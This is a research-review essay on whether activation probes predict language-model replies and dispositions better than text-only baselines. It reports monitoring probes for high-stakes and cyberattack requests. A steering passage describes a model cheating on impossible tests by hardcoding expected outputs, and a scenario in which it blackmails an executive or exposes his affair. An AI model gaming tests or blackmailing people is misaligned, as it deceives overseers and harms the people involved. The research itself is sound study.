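Perhaps a small amount of information about the prompt governs the whole continuation, wherever the network stores it. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, investigated this using only the models' outputs. They arranged logits in a large table with a row for each beginning $h$ of a text and a column for each pair of a possible continuation $f$ and a token $z$ that might follow it. The entry is the logit of $z$ after $h$ and $f$, adjusted so that the logits of all $V$ tokens average zero:

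$$M_{h,(f,z)}=\log p(z\mid h,f)-\frac1V\sum_{z'}\log p(z'\mid h,f).$$

A row describes how the model would respond to one prompt across many different continuations. If the table has rank $d$, $d$ numbers per prompt are enough to reconstruct that prompt's whole row.

Tables from a range of open models were close to low-rank, which the softmax bottleneck doesn't guarantee. The bottleneck limits the rank for each continuation separately, so with 1,000 continuations and a width of 4,096, it would allow a rank of about four million, given enough rows. For OLMo-7b, enlarging the table barely changed how the quality of approximations varied with their rank, from 5 to 500. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early.

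Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate text. They expressed the row for one prompt as a weighted sum of the rows for unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. They then continued the first prompt without giving it to the model, by combining the logits for the other prompts at each step. The continuations were coherent, and their token probabilities were closer to the model's own than those of several strong baselines, such as earlier checkpoints from the model's training.

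In a second paper, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, describe how such a model would generate text if the rank were exactly $d$. The prompt determines a state $s_0$ of $d$ numbers, and then

$$y_t\sim\operatorname{softmax}(B_t\,s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=A_{y_t,t}\,s_{t-1}.$$

The matrix $B_t$ turns the state into logits, and the sampled token selects the matrix $A_{y_t,t}$ that updates the state. The two views are therefore less opposed than they seem. In the example with tokens A and B, the initial state would already determine the log-odds of A against B (0.41), of a warm reply after A (2.94) and of a warm reply after B (−2.20), but which branch the reply takes would still depend on the token sampled.

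Real models fit this description only approximately. For OLMo2-1b, with beginnings and continuations of up to 20 tokens, the average error fell roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, where $d$ is the rank, so halving the error would take about a thousand times the rank if the trend continued. The state is a mathematical summary of the outputs and need not correspond to any single activation. The network could spread its information over the keys and values of the whole prompt, and a probe at the last prompt token might then read only part of it.

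## Whether activations tell more than the text of the prompt

A probe can read one activation or all of them, but the network computes every one of them from the prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, $\theta$ the weights, $h=f_\theta(x)$ the activations and $m$ the user's actual mood. With fixed weights,

$$I(m;h)\le I(m;x),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If a furious user writes a perfectly polite message, the activations contain no more trace of the fury than the message does.

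But the inequality compares what an ideal reader could extract, and real classifiers extract less. Suppose $a$ is 1 if the user's words express praise and −1 if they express complaint, and $b$ is 1 if the event is good and −1 if it is bad. We count a message as ironic when the two signs differ, as in "Great, they've cancelled my flight", where $a=1$ and $b=-1$. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear classifier on $a$ and $b$ gets three of the four right. If a network adds the product $ab$ as a third entry, a linear classifier gets all four right, even though $ab$ is computed from $a$ and $b$. A language model has learned many such computations from its training text, and a probe trained on a thousand labelled prompts can use them.

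The model's reply is a different kind of target because it depends on the weights as well as the prompt. Someone with the weights could compute the reply's probabilities from the text, but a text-only predictor has to learn from examples how the model tends to reply. If developers retrain the model, its reply to the same prompt may change, while a text-only predictor fitted to the old model would make the same prediction as before. Zhao and colleagues' models, for example, refused some requests at first and accepted them after fine-tuning. Activations are intermediate results of the computation that produces the reply, so across models with different weights they can contain information about the reply that the text lacks. A probe benefits only if what it measures changed along with the behaviour, and the harmfulness reading in those models hardly changed.

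### Different prompts give different vectors

One might expect the vector at the last prompt token to lose most of the text, since it has only a few thousand numbers for a prompt of any length. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in theory it loses nothing. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the final-layer vector at the last token of a text $s$, then for any two texts within the model's maximum length

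$$s\neq s'\;\Rightarrow\;r(s;\theta)\neq r(s';\theta)$$

with probability one. The probability concerns the random initial weights, and the result still holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps. It requires smooth activation functions in the feed-forward layers and exact arithmetic.

The proof treats the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. A single choice of weights that gives the two texts different vectors rules out the first case. For example, the weights can make an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the texts differ. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that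 a training step cannot compress a region of nonzero volume into the zero-volume set.

They then compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

An algorithm called SipIt uses the result to recover text. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model reproduces the vector recorded at that position. Because attention is causal, each candidate can be tested without knowing the later tokens. SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2-small, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the vectors at all positions. Recovering the text from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future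 work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible only if someone can actually find the inverse.

With injectivity, the inequality above becomes an equality, so the last vector contains all the information about the user's mood that the prompt contains. It also contains every other detail of the prompt, such as the position of each comma. The theorem applies even to an untrained network with random weights. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. A successful probe shows that a simple function, fitted to a limited number of examples, can extract the information, which we already knew was present by the same argument. To find out whether the network has made the information easier to extract, we have to try the same task from the text.

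### Event types in unfinished stories

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* made that comparison for events in stories. The study gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model marked 23,355 events, about twelve per story, and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. An event could have more than one label. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

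At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event, the one after it, and so on. The researchers scored the predictions by average precision, which is high when a predictor ranks the cases that have a label above those that don't. A predictor that rates every case the same gets an average precision equal to the proportion of cases that have the label. The researchers trained the same kind of linear classifier for the text-only baselines, but on embeddings, which are vectors of 3,072 numbers that a separate model computed from the story so far. One baseline embedded the whole text, and the other averaged the embeddings of successive chunks.

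The probes beat the constant predictor for at least the next four events in every model. They beat both text baselines only for the next event.

| Model | Constant score | Better text baseline | Activations | Advantage over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 | 0.081 |

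The text alone provided 57 to 81% of the probe's gain over the constant predictor, depending on the model. When the probe is compared with the text baselines, there is evidence that the activations reveal more than the visible story for only one event that the model has yet to write. Without those baselines, the results would have suggested that the activations reveal four or more such events.

Even that advantage may shrink against stronger text predictors, which the researchers acknowledge they did not try. The embeddings came from a general-purpose model that was not trained to predict stories. The lack of a clear advantage at longer distances is weak evidence that none exists, because fewer stories have that many events left. At the longest distances, only 5 to 12 test stories remained for each model.

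The study also cannot show what a model has prepared before it starts to write. All 500 stories from one model begin with the same prompt, so every difference the probes detected came from the sampled tokens.

### Correctness after 48 tokens

A stronger text reader can eliminate the probe's advantage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules, answering "True", "False" or "Unknown". Kirin sampled four answers per question and averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens. A linear probe then used these averages to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens, so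 that the probe could not simply check a finished answer.

Several other predictors were given the same task, including two language models that Kirin fine-tuned to read the prompt and the same 48 tokens.

| Input to the predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 sampled tokens | 0.515 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Text, as weighted counts of words and letter sequences | 0.641 |
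| Length of the prompt and of the required proof | 0.686 |
| Activations | 0.758 |
| Text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 |

The activations beat the word counts by 0.118 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.206). The difference from DeBERTa was −0.012 (interval −0.081 to 0.054), so neither was clearly better. If Kirin had tried only the word counts and Qwen, the activations would have seemed to contain information that could not be read from the text.

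The DeBERTa result is also fragile. Models sometimes state more than one final answer. When Kirin based the labels on the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe reached 0.777. Only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong under the original labels, so all these figures are rough. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683.

The table also shows that two simple facts about the question predicted correctness fairly well. For the second set, Kirin therefore combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, including the length of the proof and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681, almost the same as the activations alone. Adding the activations raised it to 0.734, but the interval for the increase just included zero (−0.006 to 0.109).

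Question difficulty can't explain all of the probe's success. Kirin also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. A classifier based on word counts did so in 75%, so the text also contained information that distinguished the answers. The difference seems to have been a kind of haste, since the wrong answer reached its conclusion first in 78% of all 237 pairs in the second set, and the probe did well mainly on those. On school maths problems and on a closely related model, the probe's results within questions (53% and 57%) were compatible with chance.

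Two answers to the same question share every activation up to the last prompt token, so no probe there could have made this comparison. The 74% was possible only after the software had sampled some tokens. Kirin also tested the activation at the last prompt token. On the harder questions, adding it to the facts about the question raised the AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. In this model, the activation before generation gave little information about success beyond the difficulty of the question.

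### Cost and accuracy compared with text classifiers

Using a fine-tuned text reader means running an additional model on every conversation. A probe reads activations that the chat model computes anyway, and adds only a few thousand multiplications per token. For companies that monitor many conversations, this difference in computation may matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares probes that read activations with separate models that read the text. The task was to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open chat model, and combined the activations at all positions in the text. The best type of probe gave each position a learned weight.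 It needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate model with 8 billion parameters. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is right only if Llama-3.3-70B is already handling the conversation.

Averaged over six test collections, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.916. The best text classifier was Llama-3.3-70B itself, run separately with instructions to judge the stakes. McKenzie and colleagues report its average as both 0.929 and 0.970, so the probe was either slightly or clearly worse. They also report two averages for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.877 and 0.916, so the probe either beat it or tied with it. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text classifier caught 55%. A classifier based on word counts did much worse than the probe.

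GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced the labels by reading the conversations, so the labels depended only on the text and on GPT-4o's own knowledge and tendencies. The probe could need less compute than a text reader or be easier to train, but its input contained no evidence beyond the text.

The training texts came in casual, polite, angry and vulnerable tones. A probe trained on one of these tones worked about as well on the others, so it wasn't just detecting that the user sounded upset. A single word could still mislead a probe. One rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". The probes did worse than nearly all the text classifiers on a collection of mental health posts, the test set closest to reading a user's emotional state, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

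As few as 32 labelled examples from a target collection noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The text classifiers were not trained on any of these examples, so the results show how adaptable the probes are, but not that activations are a better input than text.

Google has used probes in its own products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models that read the text under a fixed instruction. Their overall measure is an error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

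| Classifier | Reads | Weighted error | Missed attacks in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 2.04% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | Activations | 2.38% | 1.3% |
| Probe selected for further tests | Activations | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Text | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe on the average activation | Activations | 6.18% | 99.1% |

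Flash and Pro had lower errors than every probe in these results, although Kramár and colleagues claim at one point that their probes outperform language models. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large, so it is safer to say that the best probes came close to the larger models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the best arrangement, a probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Flash. This cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and gave a slightly lower error, though the error bars again overlap.

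The linear probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts because it averaged the activations. These prompts contain up to a million tokens, mostly program code, and one harmful request hardly changes the average. The better probes use the highest score from any short stretch of text. A tone probe that averages over a long conversation would miss a single angry sentence for the same reason.

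### Baselines for the user's tone and for the reply

A text-only baseline should receive the same text as the model, up to the same token, and train on the same labelled examples. Both predictors should be tested on prompts that have no variants in the training data. Kirin had to correct earlier results on the same family of models because related examples had ended up in both the training and test data. Length and word counts are a good start, but they are easy baselines to beat. A fine-tuned language model is harder to beat, and it is worth trying more than one, since the two in Kirin's experiment performed so differently on the same text. A large model prompted with an instruction is also useful, though it has not learned from the labelled examples what the researchers mean by "hostile" or "high-stakes".

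Activations contain no more information about the user's tone than the text of the prompt does. The labels come from people or models who read the message, or at best from the users themselves, and by the data processing inequality an ideal reader of the text could predict them as well as any probe. When a probe beats a text baseline on this task, the baseline was too weak or had too few examples. That may still be a good reason to use the probe, especially where labelled examples are scarce or running a second model would be too expensive.

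If the target is the reply, the text reader must be trained on replies from the same model, or it can't learn how that model behaves. The test also needs baselines for simpler explanations, such as the length the user asked for or the probability that the first token is "Sorry".

Another useful comparison is a probe trained on a different model's activations for the same prompts. Suppose we want to predict which complaints will get a warm reply from model A. If a probe on model B's activations does as well as one on A's, the signal probably comes from the complaints and from general knowledge of how assistants answer them. If the probe on A's activations does better, and the two models are about equally capable, the difference is evidence of something specific to A's computation. We would expect no such difference when predicting the user's tone. The embeddings in *Narrative Lookahead in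 LLMs* partly serve this purpose, but they come from a model built to represent texts, which may differ from a chat model in much more than its weights.

None of these four comparisons with text predictors concerned the tone of a reply. Such a test would also need several sampled replies per prompt, and the probe and the text reader should then both predict the average warmth of those replies.

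## Whether one reading reveals a disposition

The average warmth of several replies to one prompt still describes only that prompt. A user can make the same complaint in polite sentences, in capitals or with typos, and a model with a patient disposition should stay patient in most of these versions. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if the reply $y$ shows a certain behaviour and 0 if it does not. The rate for a single prompt $x$, and the average rate over a set $V$ of variants, are

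$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[b(y)],\qquad R=\mathbb{E}_{x\in V}[r(x)].$$

A disposition in this sense is the whole distribution of behaviour over samples and variants, and $R$ only summarises it. A model that is rude in half of its replies to every wording has $R=0.5$, and so does a model that is rude in all of its replies to half of the wordings and in none of its replies to the others.

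A reading at the last prompt token depends on one wording of the prompt. At best it reveals $r(x)$ for that wording, which does not determine the individual reply, as with the 61% ceiling in the earlier example. It is informative about $R$ only to the extent that the other wordings have similar rates.

### How to label a tendency

Dong and colleagues labelled each prompt by a single greedy reply, which can misrepresent what a model usually does. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.4, and B or C with probability 0.3 each. Of the replies that begin with A, 95% are warm, compared with 10% of the others. Greedy decoding picks A, so the label will probably be "warm". But the overall probability of a warm reply is $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.10=0.44$, so most sampled replies are not warm.

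The same prompt often produces a behaviour in some responses and not in others. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open reasoning models. They studied six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23 to 88% of the prompts produced both outcomes. The true share is probably higher, because a behaviour with a rate of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples.

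Small samples can also exaggerate differences. In one example from Kortukov and colleagues, the model complied with a request in seven of ten continuations after an opening sentence that began "Okay, so I need to", and in four of ten after one that began "Alright, so I need to". They conclude that minor changes in wording can have large effects, but with only ten continuations from each opening, chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size.

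*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply was a fairly reliable guide to whether models with 7 to 12 billion parameters would refuse a prompt. One reply matched the verdict from several samples 92.5% of the time overall, 98.7% with greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1. The greedy figure may reflect little more than greedy decoding's tendency to produce the same reply each time. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt, which may be enough for a majority verdict on most prompts. But a majority verdict discards the rate, so a model that is hostile in two replies out of ten would count as friendly.

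More samples of the same prompt don't help with the variation between wordings. With $k$ variants and $n$ replies to each, the standard error of the estimate of $R$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(r)}{k}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{kn}} .$$

If $R$ is 0.5 and the rates for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.2, then estimating $R$ from 100 replies to one wording gives a standard error of about 21 percentage points. Using five replies to each of 20 wordings, also 100 in total, reduces it to about 6 points.

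The choice of label also affects how well a probe appears to work. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve a problem. For one small maths model, the probe predicted the success of a greedy answer with an AUROC of 0.84, and that of a majority vote over five answers with 0.76. They suggest that greedy outcomes are generally easier to predict, but the other two models do not support this (0.79 for greedy against 0.80 for majority vote, and 0.68 against 0.85). Even when greedy outcomes are easier to predict, that does not make them a better measure of the model's tendency to solve the problem.

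Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted success rates for two maths models with a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.47 for a classifier based on word frequencies. For gpt-oss-20b, the correlation fell from 0.58 with little written reasoning to 0.40 with a lot. More reasoning puts more sampled tokens between the reading and the answer, which should make the answer harder to predict. Imprecise labels may also have contributed, since each rate for this model came from only five answers. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all five right in 59% of cases, and its measured rate is then 100%.

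Kortukov and colleagues also trained linear probes on rates, but took readings at the end of each sentence of the reasoning and the answer. The probes identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already appeared, did worse, especially early in the reasoning. Persona vectors also come from finished replies, so they may have the same weakness.

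A reading from the prompt can also help predict how much the replies will vary. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained networks to predict the average activation over a reply from Qwen3.5-9B's activations on the prompt. They used 500,000 prompts from real conversations, with four sampled replies to each. On new prompts from the same collection, one version's predictions of how much the replies would vary had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the actual variability, although it overestimated the variance by about half. On two other collections, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.68. The result shows that activations from a single pass over the prompt contain some information about the distribution of replies, though the study measured variability in activations, not in tone.

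### The search for a lasting emotional state

A mood would be a simple kind of disposition. An angry speaker may talk calmly about the weather and still be more likely to snap at the next remark. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their 171 emotion directions mostly followed the current phrase, so they looked separately for a direction that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the words expressed it.

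They generated dialogues with a preamble that gave a character an emotion, and varied how this emotion related to what the character said. They then trained one logistic regression to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the data. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| How the emotion relates to the character's words | Accuracy |
|---|---|
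| Expressed naturally | 71.3% |
| Hidden | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Not expressed, character writes a story | 76.0% |
| Not expressed, character discusses others | 82.6% |

The probe seemed to detect emotions that the speakers never showed. But in natural documents, it responded most strongly to unemotional passages, and its activations were very weak. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The order of the rows fits this suspicion, since it would be strange if hidden emotions were really easier to detect than expressed ones. A language model may have a recognisable way of writing a character who hides anger. If the network also processed the preamble, attention could have retrieved the emotion directly from there.

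A linear probe would miss a lasting state with a non-linear form. Sofroniew and colleagues also raise the possibility that the state exists only in the keys and values of earlier tokens. The network could then look up evidence of anger from the first message when it matters in the fifth, and the activations in between would not need to contain it. An apparently steady mood could be the same emotion computed afresh at each step. A probe at the last prompt token would detect the anger only if the network had just retrieved it there.

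A model's weights can also hold a tendency that doesn't affect its activations on a particular prompt. A model may be disposed to answer insults calmly even while it is formatting a table, but formatting the table doesn't require it to compute how it would respond to an insult. One can look for such tendencies by averaging readings over many prompts and comparing models. Sofroniew and colleagues did this at the colon after "Assistant", before and after the training that turned the pretrained network into a chat assistant. The training raised readings such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated with those on emotionally difficult ones at 0.90. A shift this consistent is closer to a disposition than any single reading is, though the study illustrated its effect with individual replies and did not measure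 rates of behaviour across these prompts.

### Cheating without a desperate tone

Sofroniew and colleagues did measure rates in the same study's steering experiments. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its program. It cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at a tenth of the usual activation length, and in about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect, with cheating in about 65% of runs when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it.

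One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists all increased in regular steps, so a shortcut formula could pass the tests but would give wrong sums for other lists. Without steering, the model used such a shortcut in 30% of runs. Adding "desperate" at half the maximum strength raised this to 100%, as did subtracting "calm". Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

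The two ways of reaching 100% produced different tones. After the researchers subtracted "calm", the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and celebrated when the tests passed. In the example with "desperate" added, the model explained its shortcut calmly, with no clear sign of desperation. A reply's tone therefore doesn't always reflect the model's tendency to act, and someone who checked only the tone would miss the change in behaviour. The study presents this as an example and does not report how often the text stayed neutral.

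Other emotions had less predictable effects. In the blackmail scenario, adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail rarer. Subtracting "nervous" made it more common, and the model's replies then sounded confident and showed few moral reservations. Blackmail was most common when "angry" was added at a low strength and became less common at higher strengths, partly because the model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company instead of using it as a threat. Here, a linear probe for "angry" would wrongly assign the highest risk of blackmail to the strongest readings.

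Timing also limits what a reading taken before generation can show. In an unsteered run of the summing task, the "desperate" reading was low at first and rose after the tests failed. The tests had not yet failed at the last prompt token, so a reading there could reflect at most how the model tends to respond to such tasks.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant numbers in physics problems

A more direct test is whether a reading from one prompt can predict how a model responds to several versions of it. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer. They verified this with a computer algebra system. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the floor area of the laboratory, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct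 answered all four versions correctly, but its log-probability for the correct answer was 1.03 nats lower in the last version than in the first, so the probability fell by a factor of 2.8.

If $a$ is the correct answer, $x_0$ the first version and $x_j$ any of the others, the sensitivity of a family is

$$S=\max_{j\neq 0}\big[\log p(a\mid x_0)-\log p(a\mid x_j)\big].$$

Mishra and colleagues called a family sensitive if $S$ was at least 0.5 nats, a threshold they fixed before training any probe. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen met it. This label covers variants of a prompt, as a disposition should, but it is based on the probability of one fixed answer, not on what the model writes in repeated samples. For one problem about torque, the log-probability fell from −45.5 to −55.6, which counts as extreme sensitivity even though the model would almost never produce the scored text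 at either probability.

The researchers trained linear probes at the last prompt token and tested each on families left out of training.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, trained to predict whether the answer is correct | 0.766 |
| Activations, averaged over four versions | 0.760 |
| Activations, one version | 0.747 |
| Entropy of the next-token distribution | 0.727 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.651 |
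| Input embeddings | 0.567 |

The main result of 0.760 uses four readings, one from each version, while a single reading gives 0.747. Both figures come from the best of 28 layers. The activations clearly contain more information than the embeddings, but their advantage over the entropy of the next-token distribution is uncertain (0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141). A probe for correctness predicted sensitivity just as well, so part of the signal may be the difficulty of the problem. After Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the sensitivity score that correctness explained, the sensitivity probe still reached 0.738.

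The families also contain three types of misleading detail, or cue. The rate of sensitivity was 34% for irrelevant quantities such as floor area, 53% for distractors with the same units as the answer, and 100% for the five families that restated one quantity in different units. A predictor that detected only the type of cue would therefore do better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60 across the 140 families, calculated from the published counts.

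This problem is larger in a test on 15 families that the researchers wrote after training the probe. The AUROC was 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 among the five families with same-unit distractors and 0.688 among the ten with restated units. Eight of those ten were sensitive, compared with two of the five, and the probe gave higher scores to the restated units. Ranking families by type alone would give an AUROC of 0.70. The probe does more than identify the type, since a probe trained and tested only on same-unit distractors reached 0.728 in the original collection. But its most confident errors were harmless problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no misleading number close to the answer. It seems to detect risky kinds of problem better than the numbers that cause the effect.

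### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Half of the families in the physics study were sensitive, but the behaviours that developers most want to predict are usually rare. Suppose that 1% of prompts lead to a behaviour, and a probe catches 90% of these with false alarms on 5% of the others. Among 10,000 prompts, 100 lead to the behaviour, and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900, which is 495. The share of correct alarms is

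$$\frac{0.90\times0.01}{0.90\times0.01+0.05\times0.99}=\frac{90}{90+495}\approx15\%.$$

The AUROC doesn't measure what share of alarms are correct. It measures how often a positive case scores higher than a negative one, so it is the same whether positive cases are common or rare. If the false alarm rate on harmless prompts were 0.5% instead of 5%, about 65% of the alarms would be correct.

Real probes may be much worse than the one in this example. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable families, the physics probe caught only 29% of the sensitive ones, and the entropy baseline caught 36%. If only 1% of problems were sensitive, fewer than 3% of the probe's alarms would be correct at that threshold. Even a correct alarm may be hard to confirm. If the flagged prompt produces the behaviour in 30% of samples, a developer who checks one reply will usually see nothing wrong.

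### New prompts, templates and model versions

Developers change system prompts, templates and models, so a probe for a disposition also has to work on inputs and models that differ from its training data. Mishra and colleagues kept each family together when they split the data, but 71% of the test families had relatives with a similar template in the training set. When they held out entire areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, compared with an average of 0.734 for shuffled labels (p = 0.37). Shuffled labels would normally give about 0.5, so this control may have preserved some of the structure in the data. Either way, the result does not show that the probe works in a new area.

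Some probes still work when the wording changes. *Legible Failures* (2026), a study of errors in keeping track of facts in a prompt, fitted a probe once and applied it to unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar distracting text, and prompts with more or less interfering information. The probe outperformed the model's own confidence on all six models under each of these changes. However, the changes were controlled, and real conversations may differ in many ways at once. Kramár and colleagues point out that conversations with several turns are difficult for activation probes, and irritated users are often writing after a failed exchange.

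When developers retrain a model, the direction a probe reads may rotate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful requests to later versions of the models they were trained on. The direction had rotated by up to 35°, but the probes ranked requests about as well as before. This is plausible because, even at 35°, a step along the new direction moves the projection onto the old one by $\cos35^\circ\approx0.82$ of the step's length.

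Thresholds did not transfer between datasets. If all scores on a new dataset are higher by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold will flag too many prompts. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Harmfulness, though, is a property of the request, so it stays the same when the model changes. A model's disposition may change with fine-tuning, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' models, so a probe that transfers perfectly could still predict the old behaviour.

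The best method for transferring a probe may depend on what changes between training and testing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by their relation to a set of reference examples, called anchors, which different models can share. On the same model, a probe using this method and trained on one set of maths problems reached an AUROC of 0.753 on another set, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe. When the model also changed, it reached 0.705. Probes that flag unsafe content did worse when trained on curated prompts and tested on real conversations (0.651) than the other way round (0.796). A tone probe could have the same problem if its training prompts came from a language model and its test prompts from real users.

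Successful transfer can also mean that a probe picks up little that is specific to the model. He and Jiralerspong found that activations from the older Qwen2.5 forecast the replies of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. That makes forecasts easier to reuse but suggests that most of the signal comes from the prompt and from what assistants generally do with it. The physics probes transferred less well between models, with AUROCs of 0.606 to 0.725. Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on only 23% of the problems, and 25 of the 140 families were sensitive in both Llama and Qwen. Sensitivity therefore depends partly on the individual model, and a probe for a disposition needs to capture that part.

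### A test for warm replies to complaints

To test whether one reading predicts how warmly a chat model responds to complaints, we could write 300 situations, such as a lost parcel or code that doesn't run, with ten wordings of each. We would sample ten replies to every wording at the temperature the product uses. Raters who don't see the readings would score the 30,000 replies for warmth. If the raters are language models, people would check a sample of the scores. The probe would then use the activation for one wording to predict the average warmth of the replies to the other nine.

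All wordings of a situation, and any situations built from the same template, should go together in either the training data or the test data. We would choose the layer and threshold using only the training data. Besides a text reader, the baselines would include a classifier given only the next-token distribution, since the entropy baseline scored so close to the probe in the physics study. Mishra and colleagues recommend scoring a probe and its baselines on the same resampled families and reporting an interval for the difference between them, because comparing separate intervals can lead readers to miss a real advantage or see one that isn't there.

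The labels are noisy too, so no probe can predict them perfectly. To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, we could split the replies to each wording in half and see how well the average warmth of one half predicts that of the other. We should also report the correlation separately for each system prompt, in case the probe detects only whether the developer has asked for a kind assistant.

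If the probe passes, we could add its direction to the activation at the last prompt token only, then sample new replies to see whether that activation influences the rate. The last test would use real users' complaints in their natural proportions, with the probe and threshold unchanged. We would repeat it with newly sampled replies after the model's next update, because the old labels describe the old model's replies.
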